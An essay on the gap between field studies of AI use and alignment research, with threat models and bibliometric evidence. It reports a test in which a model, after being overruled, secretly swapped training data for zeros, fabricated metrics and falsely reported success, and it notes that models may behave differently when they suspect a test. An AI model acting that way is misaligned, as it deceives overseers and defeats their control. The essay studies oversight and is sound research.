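# Why field studies of deployed AI seldom inform alignment research, and attempts to connect them

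## Field research, alignment research and the two threats at issue

Field researchers study artificial intelligence (AI) where people use it. They interview users, watch them at work, or go through records of what they did. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, and to detect when a system pursues something else. Many worry about systems that people could no longer control. Both groups care about what happens when a person supervises an AI system, but field findings seldom change what alignment researchers do. Two works from the summer of 2026 illustrate the gap between the two fields.

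Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, asked how software developers oversee coding agents, which are programs built on a language model that plan a piece of programming work, write the code and run commands on their own. They interviewed 17 experienced developers by video in July and August 2025, for about an hour each. They offered no definition of oversight. They asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's run, then sorted the transcripts in three rounds, from phrases the developers had used to 13 themes to two broad categories. The result is a description of four kinds of work (setting limits beforehand, planning jointly with the agent, watching it run, reviewing what it made) and some shortcuts, such as taking passed tests as proof that the code is right. Dhanorkar and colleagues wrote for scholars of fairness,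 accountability and transparency in computing, for companies that build agents, and for engineering organisations. Their advice to the builders is mostly about interfaces, such as the suggestion that a tool for comparing versions of code could also show the agent's reasons for its changes.

The same summer, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, reported tests of whether AI models secretly work against the people they work for. The researchers wrote fictional workplace scenarios, placed a model in each, had a second AI agent run the simulation, and read the transcripts for failures. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro served as research agent on a project to remove certain internal features from a model during training. In the backstory, the agent had objected to the experiment and the project lead, Maya, had overruled it. In one run, the agent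 secretly replaced the real data the training job needed with a file of zeros. The job ran for three hours without the intended effect, and the agent reported that it had completed successfully. It disclosed the swap only when Maya asked directly whether the run had used the approved files.

Lynch and colleagues then ran that scenario 20 times on each of 12 models and had another model sort the transcripts. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. One other model interfered covertly once, and the remaining ten never did in 200 runs. The researchers caution that these are not rates to expect in ordinary use. They had gone looking for failures and had refined this scenario partly on Gemini. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini also wrote that it might be in a test.

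They address the work to AI developers and auditors, and results of this type already have a route to those readers. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, collects its work on deceptive behaviour in models on a page called *Scheming research*. The page has 16 entries for tests connected with releases by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between August 2024 and July 2026, filed under system cards, the documents that developers publish to describe a new model and its testing. Every entry concerns the model rather than the people who would supervise it.

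Each study is weak where the other is strong. Maya is a fictional character, so the test cannot show whether a real project lead would have asked her question at the end of a long week. Interviews can begin to show that, but the 17 developers could report only the mistakes they had noticed. Anything an agent had hidden from them would be missing from the transcripts.

### Terms

A field study is research on AI in the setting where people use it, by observation, interviews, participation or records of use. It can be any size. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers on much the same subject as the 17 interviews. Safety researchers use a similar term, "field test", sometimes more broadly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines field-testing as the evaluation of a system's performance and impact in a real operational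 environment, which is close to a field study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term for more activities, including rewards for users who report flaws and "uplift studies". An uplift study compares how well people do a task, such as planning a cyberattack, with and without an AI system. It has human participants, but it can consist entirely of a task set by the researchers, in which case it doesn't show how any particular workplace runs.

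Sociotechnical research studies an AI system together with the people, rules and organisations that determine its effects. The term comes from field research in British coal mines around 1949. Trist (1981) recalls in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* that Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the Tavistock Institute in London, went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire. There he found teams on a new seam sharing out roles and shifts among themselves, with little supervision, high output and few absences. Trist and his colleagues came to see a workplace as a combination of people and equipment whose performance depends on how well the two fit.

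Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue intended goals and to detect when they do not. A system that does not is misaligned, and this can happen without anyone intending harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only while the coin was in its original place.

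AI safety and AI ethics are two overlapping research communities. The AI safety community focuses on severe risks from capable systems, while the AI ethics community focuses on harms and injustice from systems already in use. Researchers disagree about where the border between them should be. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI belongs to AI safety, including work on bias and privacy. They also show that researchers often use the label more narrowly, for catastrophic risks from future systems, and treat misinformation, data theft or algorithmic bias as marginal to it.

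Neither label implies a particular method, and much AI ethics research is computational or philosophical rather than field research. For example, *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026), a doctoral thesis on evaluating generative AI as a "sociotechnical" system, relies mainly on a benchmark, although its vocabulary suggests fieldwork. The benchmark puts questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, to a language model and compares the spread of the model's answers with the spread among human respondents. Much of the rest of the thesis is philosophical argument about what it means to measure a model, and neither part requires observing people as they use AI.

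Alignment researchers sometimes study people too. Part of their field concerns "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe one way to test solutions, in which a non-expert supervises a model that is more capable in some domain and an expert then judges how well the supervision worked. This is research on human oversight, which is what people do to review, interrupt, correct or stop an AI system. But it is not a field study, because the supervisor has no other work to do, no colleagues waiting, and no reason to approve something without checking it properly.

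### Two threat models

A threat model describes a chain of events that would lead to harm. Alignment researchers use threat models to decide what to test, so a field finding that isn't relevant to any event in the chain is of little use to them.

Loss of control is a threat model in which AI systems act against human intent and people cannot detect, stop or correct them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three conditions for it: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that provides the opportunity. The failure of the people in charge is implicit in the idea of control, and it is worth writing out as a step of its own:

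1. An AI system becomes capable of undermining human control. It can plan and act on its own, conceal what it does and get around attempts to stop it.
2. The system has a disposition to use these abilities against what people intend, either because someone directed it to or because it is misaligned.
3. People deploy it where it has an opportunity to do harm, with access to important systems and permission to act on them.
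4. The people responsible do not detect what it is doing, or they detect it and cannot correct it.

Experts disagree widely about how likely the whole chain is. Tests on models bear most directly on capability and disposition. Opportunity and detection depend much more on people, specifically on who grants an agent which permissions, under what commercial pressure, and how closely anyone checks afterwards. The evidence on developers' oversight is therefore relevant to loss of control.

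Gradual disempowerment is a threat model in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation, without any sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out the argument in six claims, which come down to four steps:

1. AI replaces human participation. Companies, governments and producers of culture hand over work and decisions because the machine alternative is more competitive.
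2. Institutions have weaker incentives to serve people. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits, for example, depends less on its citizens' labour and has less reason to see that they are represented.
3. The changes reinforce one another across institutions. Companies that profit from replacing people can use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier.
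4. People lose the means to reverse the process, because they no longer command enough resources or influence to do so.

This outcome could follow even if no AI system deceived anyone and every system did what its owner asked, so Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. A test like the one with Maya and the file of zeros would detect nothing. The relevant evidence would come from firms, public offices and households, and from how their dependence on people changes over the years. The argument has critics, and one key disagreement is about its first step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that economists disagree about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people can.

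The terms "loss of control" and "gradual disempowerment" overlap in the literature. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes "active" loss of control, in which systems undermine oversight, from "passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that their control erodes, and its chapter on the subject deals with the active form. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both forms in its definition and treats gradual disempowerment as one route to losing control. It makes sense to separate the two threats when asking what field research can contribute, because a researcher who spends an hour with a developer may learn something about whether a person would catch a misbehaving agent but very little about whether a government still needs its taxpayers.

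### From a finding to its use

Five things have to happen before a field finding changes alignment research:

1. Someone produces it.
2. Alignment researchers read it.
3. They accept it as evidence.
4. Someone ties it to a step of a threat model.
5. Someone turns it into an experiment, an evaluation or a design.

A finding can get stuck at any of these. One example is the finding that some developers treated passed tests as proof that an agent's code was right. Dhanorkar and colleagues had trouble recruiting outside their own company because confidentiality agreements and competition made developers elsewhere hesitant to talk, and 12 of the 17 participants worked for the same firm as the interviewers. An alignment researcher who read the paper might ask how common the shortcut is, but 17 interviews cannot establish that, and Dhanorkar and colleagues do not claim that they can.

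The link to a threat model, however, is clear. A reviewer who looks only at test results will fail to detect a system that produces good results while doing something else. Lynch and colleagues report that in some runs of the scenario with Maya, Gemini 3.1 Pro altered the training code and fabricated the metrics that the team expected to see. Researchers could rerun the scenario with a project lead who checks only the metrics, and count how often the sabotage goes undetected. Using real developers as the lead would be more informative but much more expensive.

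The following sections discuss these steps in turn, starting with whether alignment researchers read field studies and later covering the cost of producing them.

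## How separate the two literatures are

Two recent studies of large collections of papers give some idea of how likely alignment researchers are to come across field findings. Both compare AI safety with AI ethics. Since much AI ethics research involves no fieldwork, they only indirectly show how separate alignment research is from field research.

### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers together. They collected 102,329 papers from the 2020 to 2025 proceedings of twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics or safety. They kept the 11,831 that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". Many of these were irrelevant, so they had a language model read each title and abstract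 and discard papers whose main topic was neither field, which left 6,442. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions; one agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

Roytburg and Miller classified papers that matched only safety keywords as safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as ethics, and the rest as mixed. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. They labeled each author in the same way, using the keywords in all of that author's papers. They then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together.

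Roytburg and Miller measured homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, as the share of links that join two members of the same group. It was 83.1% in the author network and 71.2% in a second network, where the points are papers and a link means that two papers share an author. Both figures were well above what they got when they shuffled the labels at random.

The method itself produces some of the 83.1%. Co-authors share at least one paper by definition, and its keywords push both of them towards the same label. The comparison with shuffled labels doesn't correct for this, because shuffling destroys the resemblance. A purely safety author and a purely ethics author can never have written together, because their joint paper would have to match only safety keywords and only ethics keywords at once. Any link between groups must therefore involve someone with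 keywords from both lists. These mixed authors make up 51% of the network, which doesn't fit well with Roytburg and Miller's reading that over four in five collaborations are between people who work exclusively on one field.

The paper network avoids this problem, since a paper's label doesn't depend on who else its authors have worked with. It also looks less divided. Only 46.5% of the links involving a safety paper lead to another safety paper, compared with 61.6% for ethics, so people who write safety papers quite often write other things too. The overall figure can be higher than both because a link between the two fields lowers each field's percentage but counts only once in the total.

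Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the fields depends on very few people. In their abstract, they attribute more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers, but the underlying result concerns authors. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety authors and ethics authors, and found that 88.1% ran through the best-connected 5% of authors. When the "safety" and "ethics" labels were assigned at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Well-connected people lie on most routes between any two groups in this network, and the divide between safety and ethics adds little to this concentration.

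Removing the best-connected authors has a clearer effect on homophily, which rises from 83.1% to 85.8% without the top 100, to 89.7% without the top 200 and to 90.7% without the top 400, who make up about 9% of the network. These authors seem to work across the divide more than their colleagues.

*What holds AI safety together?* maps a smaller network and finds brokers of this kind within AI safety itself. A team of social science doctoral students linked the 1,815 people who wrote 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. Over 95% of them belong to one connected network. Those with several affiliations make up less than 10% of the total, but more than 60% of the top quarter by "betweenness", a measure of how often someone lies on the shortest route between two others. The students picked the papers by hand from landmark works and expert reading lists, so the map covers what practitioners regard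 as the canon. If field findings spread by personal contact, a few brokers could matter more than the average distance between the communities.

The distance between safety and ethics authors is modest. Of the pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9% are connected within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. The figure is 23.6% for two safety authors and 15.0% for two ethics authors. An ethics researcher is therefore slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher.

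Co-authorship is also a poor measure of reading, since researchers read and cite many people they have never written with. Roytburg and Miller chose it because they considered citations noisy and hard to interpret. They acknowledge that their results measure social and institutional separation, which does not rule out ideas passing between the fields. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes their finding as "citation homophily", although Roytburg and Miller did not analyse citations. The same paper rightly notes that separate communities need not have conflicting aims.

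### Who discusses the other field

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined the content of 3,555 papers, split almost equally between AI ethics and AI safety. The ethics papers are everything published since 2018 at the two main AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT. AI safety has no comparable conference, so they took an existing collection of peer-reviewed safety papers and added work, including preprints, from 35 laboratories and research groups and from individual researchers.

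They had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, score each paper on two scales from 1 to 4. Engagement is how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions or the tensions between the fields. A paper scores 1 if it never addresses the other field, 2 if it names or cites it in passing, 3 if the other field's positions are a major thread, and 4 if they are the central topic. Integration is how far a paper combines the concerns of both fields. A score of 1 means that it stays within one field's way of framing problems or treats the other only as an opponent, 2 that it contains topics or techniques from both without connecting them, 3 that it argues that the concerns are connected, and 4 that it builds a joint framework. Scores of 1 and 2 count as low, which gives four "modes of engagement":

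| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Of the papers with an available full text, 95.4% do not engage with the other field. Among the other 163, ethics papers tend to confront safety research. Some argue, for example, that people who worry about loss of control assume AI systems have abilities that deployed systems often lack. Safety papers tend to mention ethical concerns alongside their own without discussing what ethics researchers think, though they are also somewhat more likely than ethics papers to bridge the two fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend more bridging, particularly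 on problems that both fields already study.

It is easy to read too much into the 95.4% figure, because the study defines disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, and its scores can't show whether a refusal took place. A paper on training robots to explore safely may have no reason to discuss AI ethics. The model also had instructions not to count shared subject matter as engagement, so a safety paper on fairness still scores 1 for engagement if it ignores the views of ethics researchers.

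About 40% of the safety papers refer to AI ethics or its literature at least once, and 25% of the ethics papers refer to AI safety. Most of these references are superficial, and papers containing them usually still count as disengaged. But the references suggest that a large minority of safety researchers know of some ethics research.

The scoring is unreliable in borderline cases. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand: the 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes, and 100 from the disengaged group. Their initial agreement with the model was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. (Kappa is 0 when two raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree.) They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed and changed their own scores if the reasons convinced them. This raised kappa to 0.68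 and 0.62, but the second round was not an independent check.

Any plausible correction for the model's errors would still leave the large majority of papers classified as disengaged. The count of bridging papers is less certain, because if the model misclassified just 2% of the 3,373 papers it labeled disengaged, those 67 papers would outnumber all the bridging papers it found.

### Problems in common

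The two fields share more problems than their discussion of each other suggests. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh categorized the risks and remedies in every paper using its title and abstract. Researchers in both fields worry about opaque models, poorly specified requirements, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, undisclosed training data, data that changes after training, and malicious use. They also work on learning human values and preferences, auditing, and explaining how a system reached its output. Only one of the two authors did the categorizing, without a second person to check it.

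Ethics and safety papers can approach the same topic differently. On opaque models, ethics papers examine whether someone affected by an automated decision gets an explanation they can act on, while safety papers more often study a model's internals to monitor or control it. On interaction between people and AI, safety papers often treat people as agents in a multi-agent system, while ethics papers are more openly concerned with harm to them. Participatory methods, in which people affected by a system help shape it, are almost entirely absent from the safety papers.

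Evaluation looks like the most promising area for connecting field studies with alignment research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a second language model identify themes in the 163 papers outside the disengaged group. The most common theme, found in about three quarters of these papers in each field, was what it takes for a claim about safety to count as well supported. One of the ethics papers argues that current evaluations can measure what a model does but not how it affects people's perceptions and behaviour. Field studies could help to measure those effects.

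The fields also overlap on value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on human values. Methods for learning from human feedback come up in 25% of the bridging papers and 38% of the confrontational ones, but in only 10% of the disengaged papers. A fifth of the disengaged papers address robustness against attacks, but none of the bridging or confrontational papers do. So researchers who engage with the other field mostly discuss values and governance, while work on making models behave reliably stays within each field.

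### Labels and missing venues

How separate the two fields look depends on how AI safety is defined. There is no widely accepted definition of AI safety research, so ETO, a research tracker at Georgetown University, had to write its own. *AI safety* (2020), an early map of the field, included AI ethics and fairness. Under that definition, much of the divide would fall within one field.

The keyword lists especially affect how research on human oversight is classified. Roytburg and Miller put "human-in-the-loop", "meaningful human control" and "sociotechnical perspective" on the ethics list, and "scalable oversight" and "human feedback" on the safety list. An interview study of how people supervise AI agents would therefore probably count as ethics, while a laboratory experiment on the same kind of supervision would probably count as safety. A paper by an alignment researcher who used both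 vocabularies would count as mixed.

Both studies leave out a good deal of field research. Neither includes CHI, which *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (2025) describes as the central and most prestigious venue for research on human-computer interaction, or the journals of organisation studies, a likely place to find research on how AI changes a workplace. If an alignment paper cited an interview study from CHI, Roytburg and Miller's method would not count the citation, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's would count it only if the model classified the interviews as part of AI ethics. The omission could hide links between alignment and field research, or a wider gap than the one between safety and ethics.

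### No direct count

No one appears to have published a count of how many alignment papers cite field studies or other qualitative research, though such a count is feasible in principle. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) traced references for AI as a whole. It found that modern AI research cites mathematics and computer science most, whereas early AI researchers also drew heavily on philosophy, geography and art. The paper predates most of today's alignment literature.

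*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) is the closest substitute for a direct measure of this separation. It reviews how 94 much-cited papers on value alignment describe human values. It calls an account "thick" if it describes values as part of the social setting in which people hold them, and "thin" if it treats them purely as something to calculate with. Fieldwork is an obvious source of thick accounts, but 3% of the papers gave thick accounts and 66% gave thin ones. Only 29 of the 94 papers reported how many people had rated the model's answers.

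The 3% figure is uncertain because the readers agreed on this question only 53% of the time. The sample also leans towards research on training models with human feedback, because every paper in it cites at least one of four well-known works, most of them on that topic. It therefore provides little evidence about research on deception or loss of control. Still, even if the true share were several times higher, thick accounts would be rare in a literature that is explicitly about human values.

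Alignment research does sometimes draw on other social science. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) identified 497 alignment papers in a large archive of language-processing research and analysed 281 that dealt with socially desirable behaviour in text-based systems. They found that the papers rarely justified their design choices with social theory. Papers that did build on it typically tested a model with borrowed questionnaires, moral dilemmas or established scales of values, which are easier to turn into a benchmark than field notes are. As in Johnson's thesis, research described as "sociotechnical" does not necessarily involve observing the model in use.

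*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers dealt with high-stakes matters that arise in deployment, such as medical and financial use, persuasion or misinformation. Companies increasingly concentrated their research on aligning and testing models before release. Even the 4% and 6% shares may overstate how much of the research took place where people use the systems, because a paper about medical AI can consist entirely of benchmark scores.

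*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) includes a survey that asks safety and ethics researchers how often they do field studies and qualitative research, though this concerns the methods they use rather than what they read. To count citations directly, someone could extract the references from the 1,780 safety papers listed by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh and sort the cited works by method. They would also have to read the sentences around each citation, because an alignment paper might cite an interview study in its opening paragraph to show that oversight matters, even if the study had no effect on the experiment.

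## What each research culture accepts as evidence

A researcher can read a field study, cite it and still not count it as evidence. What researchers count depends partly on their training and on what their colleagues and reviewers will accept. Sociologists use the term "epistemic culture" for the shared practices by which a research community decides what counts as knowledge. The concept comes from the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, who watched particle physicists and molecular biologists at work. In *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), she compared the two groups and found that they differ even in what they mean by "empirical".

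### Physicists and molecular biologists

Particle physicists spend little time observing the particles they study. *The Care of the Self and Blind Variation*, Knorr Cetina's essay on the same two fields, describes two experiments at CERN, the European physics laboratory, that ran from 1978 to 1991. Between 1987 and 1990 they collected data in only four periods of about four months each. The physicists spent far more time designing, building and testing the detectors and working out how they would behave. They needed to understand the detectors this well because almost everything a detector registers is irrelevant. In the search for one particle, the Z, they kept fewer than one in ten billion events.

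These physicists give little weight to a measurement on its own. They combine it with theory and simulations of the detector, then attach a long list of possible errors. In 1991 they had about 45 competing descriptions of the inside of the proton and no way to tell which was right, so they preferred to run an analysis with all of them and treat the spread of the answers as part of the error. If a search doesn't find a particle, they still get a result by calculating a limit, such as a mass below which the particle is unlikely to exist.

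Molecular biologists handle their material every day. When a procedure fails, they usually try variations and keep what works, whereas the physicists would look for the cause. They also distrust secondhand accounts. They advise one another to do experiments in person, warn that people who were not there misread the results, and would rather visit a laboratory where a technique works than learn it from written instructions.

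Knorr Cetina does not rank the two cultures. Both have been successful, and the practices within each support one another. A physicist can correct for a known flaw in a detector by calculation, but a biologist whose virus carries the wrong gene has to make a new virus, so it would be hard to move a single practice from one field to the other. Alignment researchers who wanted to use field studies would face a similar problem, because they would also need reviewers who can judge an interview study and a way to build its results into their experiments.

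### How alignment and field researchers differ

Alignment researchers usually study a model and change its surroundings to suit the question. Lynch and colleagues, for example, refined their scenario with Maya to bring out failures. This is normal laboratory practice, and Knorr Cetina observes that laboratory scientists rarely work with objects as they occur in nature. Field researchers study a practice in its setting, such as how developers check an agent's code between other tasks. They cannot rerun a workplace 20 times on 12 models, but they may see things that nobody would have thought to simulate.

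Alignment results are also often about the worst a system can do, while field results are about what people ordinarily do or how they experience it. The harms that most concern alignment researchers are still hypothetical, because no AI system has yet escaped human control on a catastrophic scale. Field researchers mostly document harms and near misses that people can already describe. Gradual disempowerment falls in between, since its endpoint is a prediction but its early steps would leave records.

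Finally, the two groups earn credibility differently. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, which draws partly on interviews, contrasts AI researchers, who rely heavily on benchmarks, with fields that judge work through peer review and citation, where agreement forms gradually and reflects several values at once. Alignment researchers also look for code they can run, and they discuss preprints and posts on web forums, mainly LessWrong and the more selective AI Alignment Forum. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published online by Transformer, explains that a job in alignment is not enough to join the Alignment Forum, and that newcomers get in by winning the trust of existing members, for example by posting good work on LessWrong. Field researchers tend to earn trust through long contact with a site and then through peer review.

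There are plenty of exceptions. Many alignment papers go through peer review, and video interviews like those of Dhanorkar and colleagues don't involve long contact with the people interviewed.

### AI safety as a closed community

In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy published a study of the epistemic culture of AI safety. They asked how the community forms and sustains itself, and analysed four of its main activities. Online community-building, through web forums and career advice, brings people in and gives them common reading. Forecasting puts numbers on beliefs about future AI. Research papers turn the community's concerns into technical problems, and prize competitions reward work on questions the organisers choose.

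Ahmed and colleagues argue that these activities reinforce one another. They imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, follows the forum debates, takes a job building language models and keeps up with safety research through the same forums. The student learns what the problem is from the same community that provides most of the feedback on possible solutions. Researchers could share a field study with this community as a forum post or a paper, but it would not contain the forecasts or technical solutions the community is used to evaluating.

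Ahmed and her colleagues studied only AI safety and deliberately excluded AI ethics, so they cannot show which of these habits are peculiar to AI safety. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) quotes one of the study's harsher conclusions, that the community has settled on a narrow set of technical solutions and does not engage with work outside its boundaries. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's counts fit that description, but they fit AI ethics equally well, since about 95% of the papers in each field do not engage with the other.

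Transformer also describes AI safety as insular, though with more sympathy. Many of its researchers and funders live in the San Francisco Bay Area or London, where they often share offices, friends and sometimes homes. Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. The article mentions researchers who compare studies of "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue their own goals, with research on ape language 50 years ago. These researchers warn that people who already expect rogue AI may read too much into a model's behaviour.

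Safety researchers mostly respond that they need to move quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he likened to three years in other fields. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they have no time to spend writing. Peer review in computer science also has serious problems. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and enough of them have had ChatGPT do their reviews that a major conference has condemned the practice. Discussion on the forums can be faster and more detailed than peer review.

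*Views on AI aren't binary* (2024), by Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, contains a different reply. Some researchers object that critics lump together several distinct philosophies, and that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its supporters believe. This is a fair answer to attacks on the community's motives, but it doesn't address the worry that people who share an outlook may be too easily convinced by one another's evidence.

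Some insiders agree with much of the criticism. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities gave him three reasons for not publishing in the usual venues: they already worked with the people they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy. The interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) included a question about what big mistakes the AI safety community had made. In *ideas for improving epistemics in ai safety outreach*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, a community member worries that newcomers may leave a discussion confused by the arguments but convinced of the conclusion. The post also considers the opposite view, that people can do useful work without fully understanding why AI safety matters.

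Alignment researchers who need results quickly have good reason to avoid slow journals, but less reason to ignore field research, because the fieldwork itself can be quick. Dhanorkar and colleagues finished their 17 interviews in two months, and much of the delay came afterwards. If they had posted a preliminary account on a forum that autumn, alignment researchers could have used it.

### Rare failures and hidden ones

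*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) offers a better argument for being selective about evidence. It identifies two differences between alignment and mainstream AI research. The first is that most AI researchers want to show that a system can do something, while alignment researchers need to show that it will not do something, even when hostile users or unfamiliar conditions make failure more likely.

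The second difference is which results matter most. Mainstream researchers usually report average performance, which is a poor summary when losses are "fat-tailed", meaning that a few rare failures could cause most of the harm. Navaie argues that if a system passes 99.9% of its tests, a safety researcher learns more from the 0.1% it failed.

Observing ordinary use is an inefficient way to find rare failures. Suppose an agent sabotages one task in 10,000. Someone who watches it do 200 tasks has about a 2% chance of witnessing any sabotage, and might not recognise it. It would take about 30,000 tasks without a failure to establish, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in 10,000. Even this assumes that the agent behaves the same way whether or not anyone is checking. Navaie points out that advanced models may hide unsafe behaviour during an evaluation, a problem that aircraft engineers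 largely do not have.

This is a good reason to search actively for failures instead of waiting for them, but a weaker reason to prefer laboratories to workplaces. If models behave differently when they suspect a test, staged scenarios are unreliable too. In the scenario with Maya, Gemini 3.1 Pro often wrote that it might be in a test. Large collections of records from real use would avoid some of this problem.

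The argument also applies only to the AI system's behaviour. The chance that sabotage succeeds is the chance that a system attempts it multiplied by the chance that nobody catches the attempt. The chance of an attempt may be tiny and hard to observe, but the chance of missing one depends on what supervisors do every day. Dhanorkar and colleagues found shortcuts, such as trusting passed tests, with only 17 interviews. The interviews don't show how common such shortcuts are, but these are not rare events of the kind that worries Navaie.

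Navaie describes safety as a product of how people develop, evaluate and deploy a system within institutions, and he does not try to exclude field evidence. He thinks alignment research falls short of its own needs. In a pilot study, he examined ten alignment papers: four on training models with human feedback, three on safety evaluation or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), two on the internal workings of models and one on robustness. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim.

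With only ten papers, the 95% confidence interval for that result runs from 0% to 27.8%. Navaie was also the only coder, so nobody else checked his judgements. He is working on a larger study with at least 30 papers and two coders. He concludes from the pilot that independent verification cannot be common in alignment research, but his measure makes a low score likely in any field, because a new paper can hardly cite a replication that others will attempt only after reading it. Authors could arrange an outside audit before publication, but without papers from other fields for comparison, it is hard to say whether alignment researchers do this less often than other researchers.

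Only four of the ten papers in the pilot reported worst-case or adversarial results, the three on evaluation or red-teaming and the one on robustness. None of the six papers on human feedback or model internals did. If the larger study finds the same pattern, dismissing field studies because they don't address the worst case would also mean dismissing much of alignment research.

### Accidents beyond the model

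Researchers who study real accidents often reach a different view of where safety problems lie. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a widely cited paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, treats accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that can arise when, for instance, a machine learning system's designers specify the wrong objective, and it sets out five technical problems. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Raji and Dobbe looked for real cases that fitted three of them.

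Safe exploration is the problem of letting a system learn without causing harm along the way. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify her as a pedestrian, and the car's human operator was distracted by a phone. Federal investigators gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They also found that Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did. They listed this weak oversight as a contributing factor and traced it to an inadequate safety culture.

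Raji and Dobbe pair this with a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system, which meets the technical requirement that a person should be able to interrupt it safely, but did nothing. Investigators listed overreliance on automation among the causes and found that Tesla's checks for contact with the steering wheel did not keep drivers engaged.

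Raji and Dobbe illustrate the problem of scalable oversight with a cancer treatment adviser built on IBM's Watson, in which a Texas hospital invested $62 million over five years. Privacy laws kept the developers from getting patient records, so they used medical guidelines and journal articles instead. The advice was often too general to help, and when the project ended, no doctor was confident enough to use it on real patients. Their example of harmful side effects is Netflix's contest to improve its recommendations, which put subscribers' private viewing records at risk. They argue that some side effects persist because the people in charge value the benefits more, even when they know about the harm.

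Raji and Dobbe chose cases that fitted their argument, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how often organisational failures cause accidents. Better perception software could also have prevented both crashes. Still, people could have intervened in each crash but did not, and an engineer who tested only whether the override worked would have missed that problem. Neither crash involved deception by the car, so the crashes cannot resolve the concern about systems that hide their behaviour.

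System safety, a branch of engineering with roots in industries such as aviation and energy, offers a general account of such accidents. Nancy Leveson, one of its pioneers, treats safety as an "emergent" property, one that comes from how equipment, people, procedures and management work together. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) summarises her accident model, STAMP, which represents a system as a hierarchy in which controllers act on the processes below them and receive feedback. An accident happens when this control is inadequate, which is possible even if every part works as specified.

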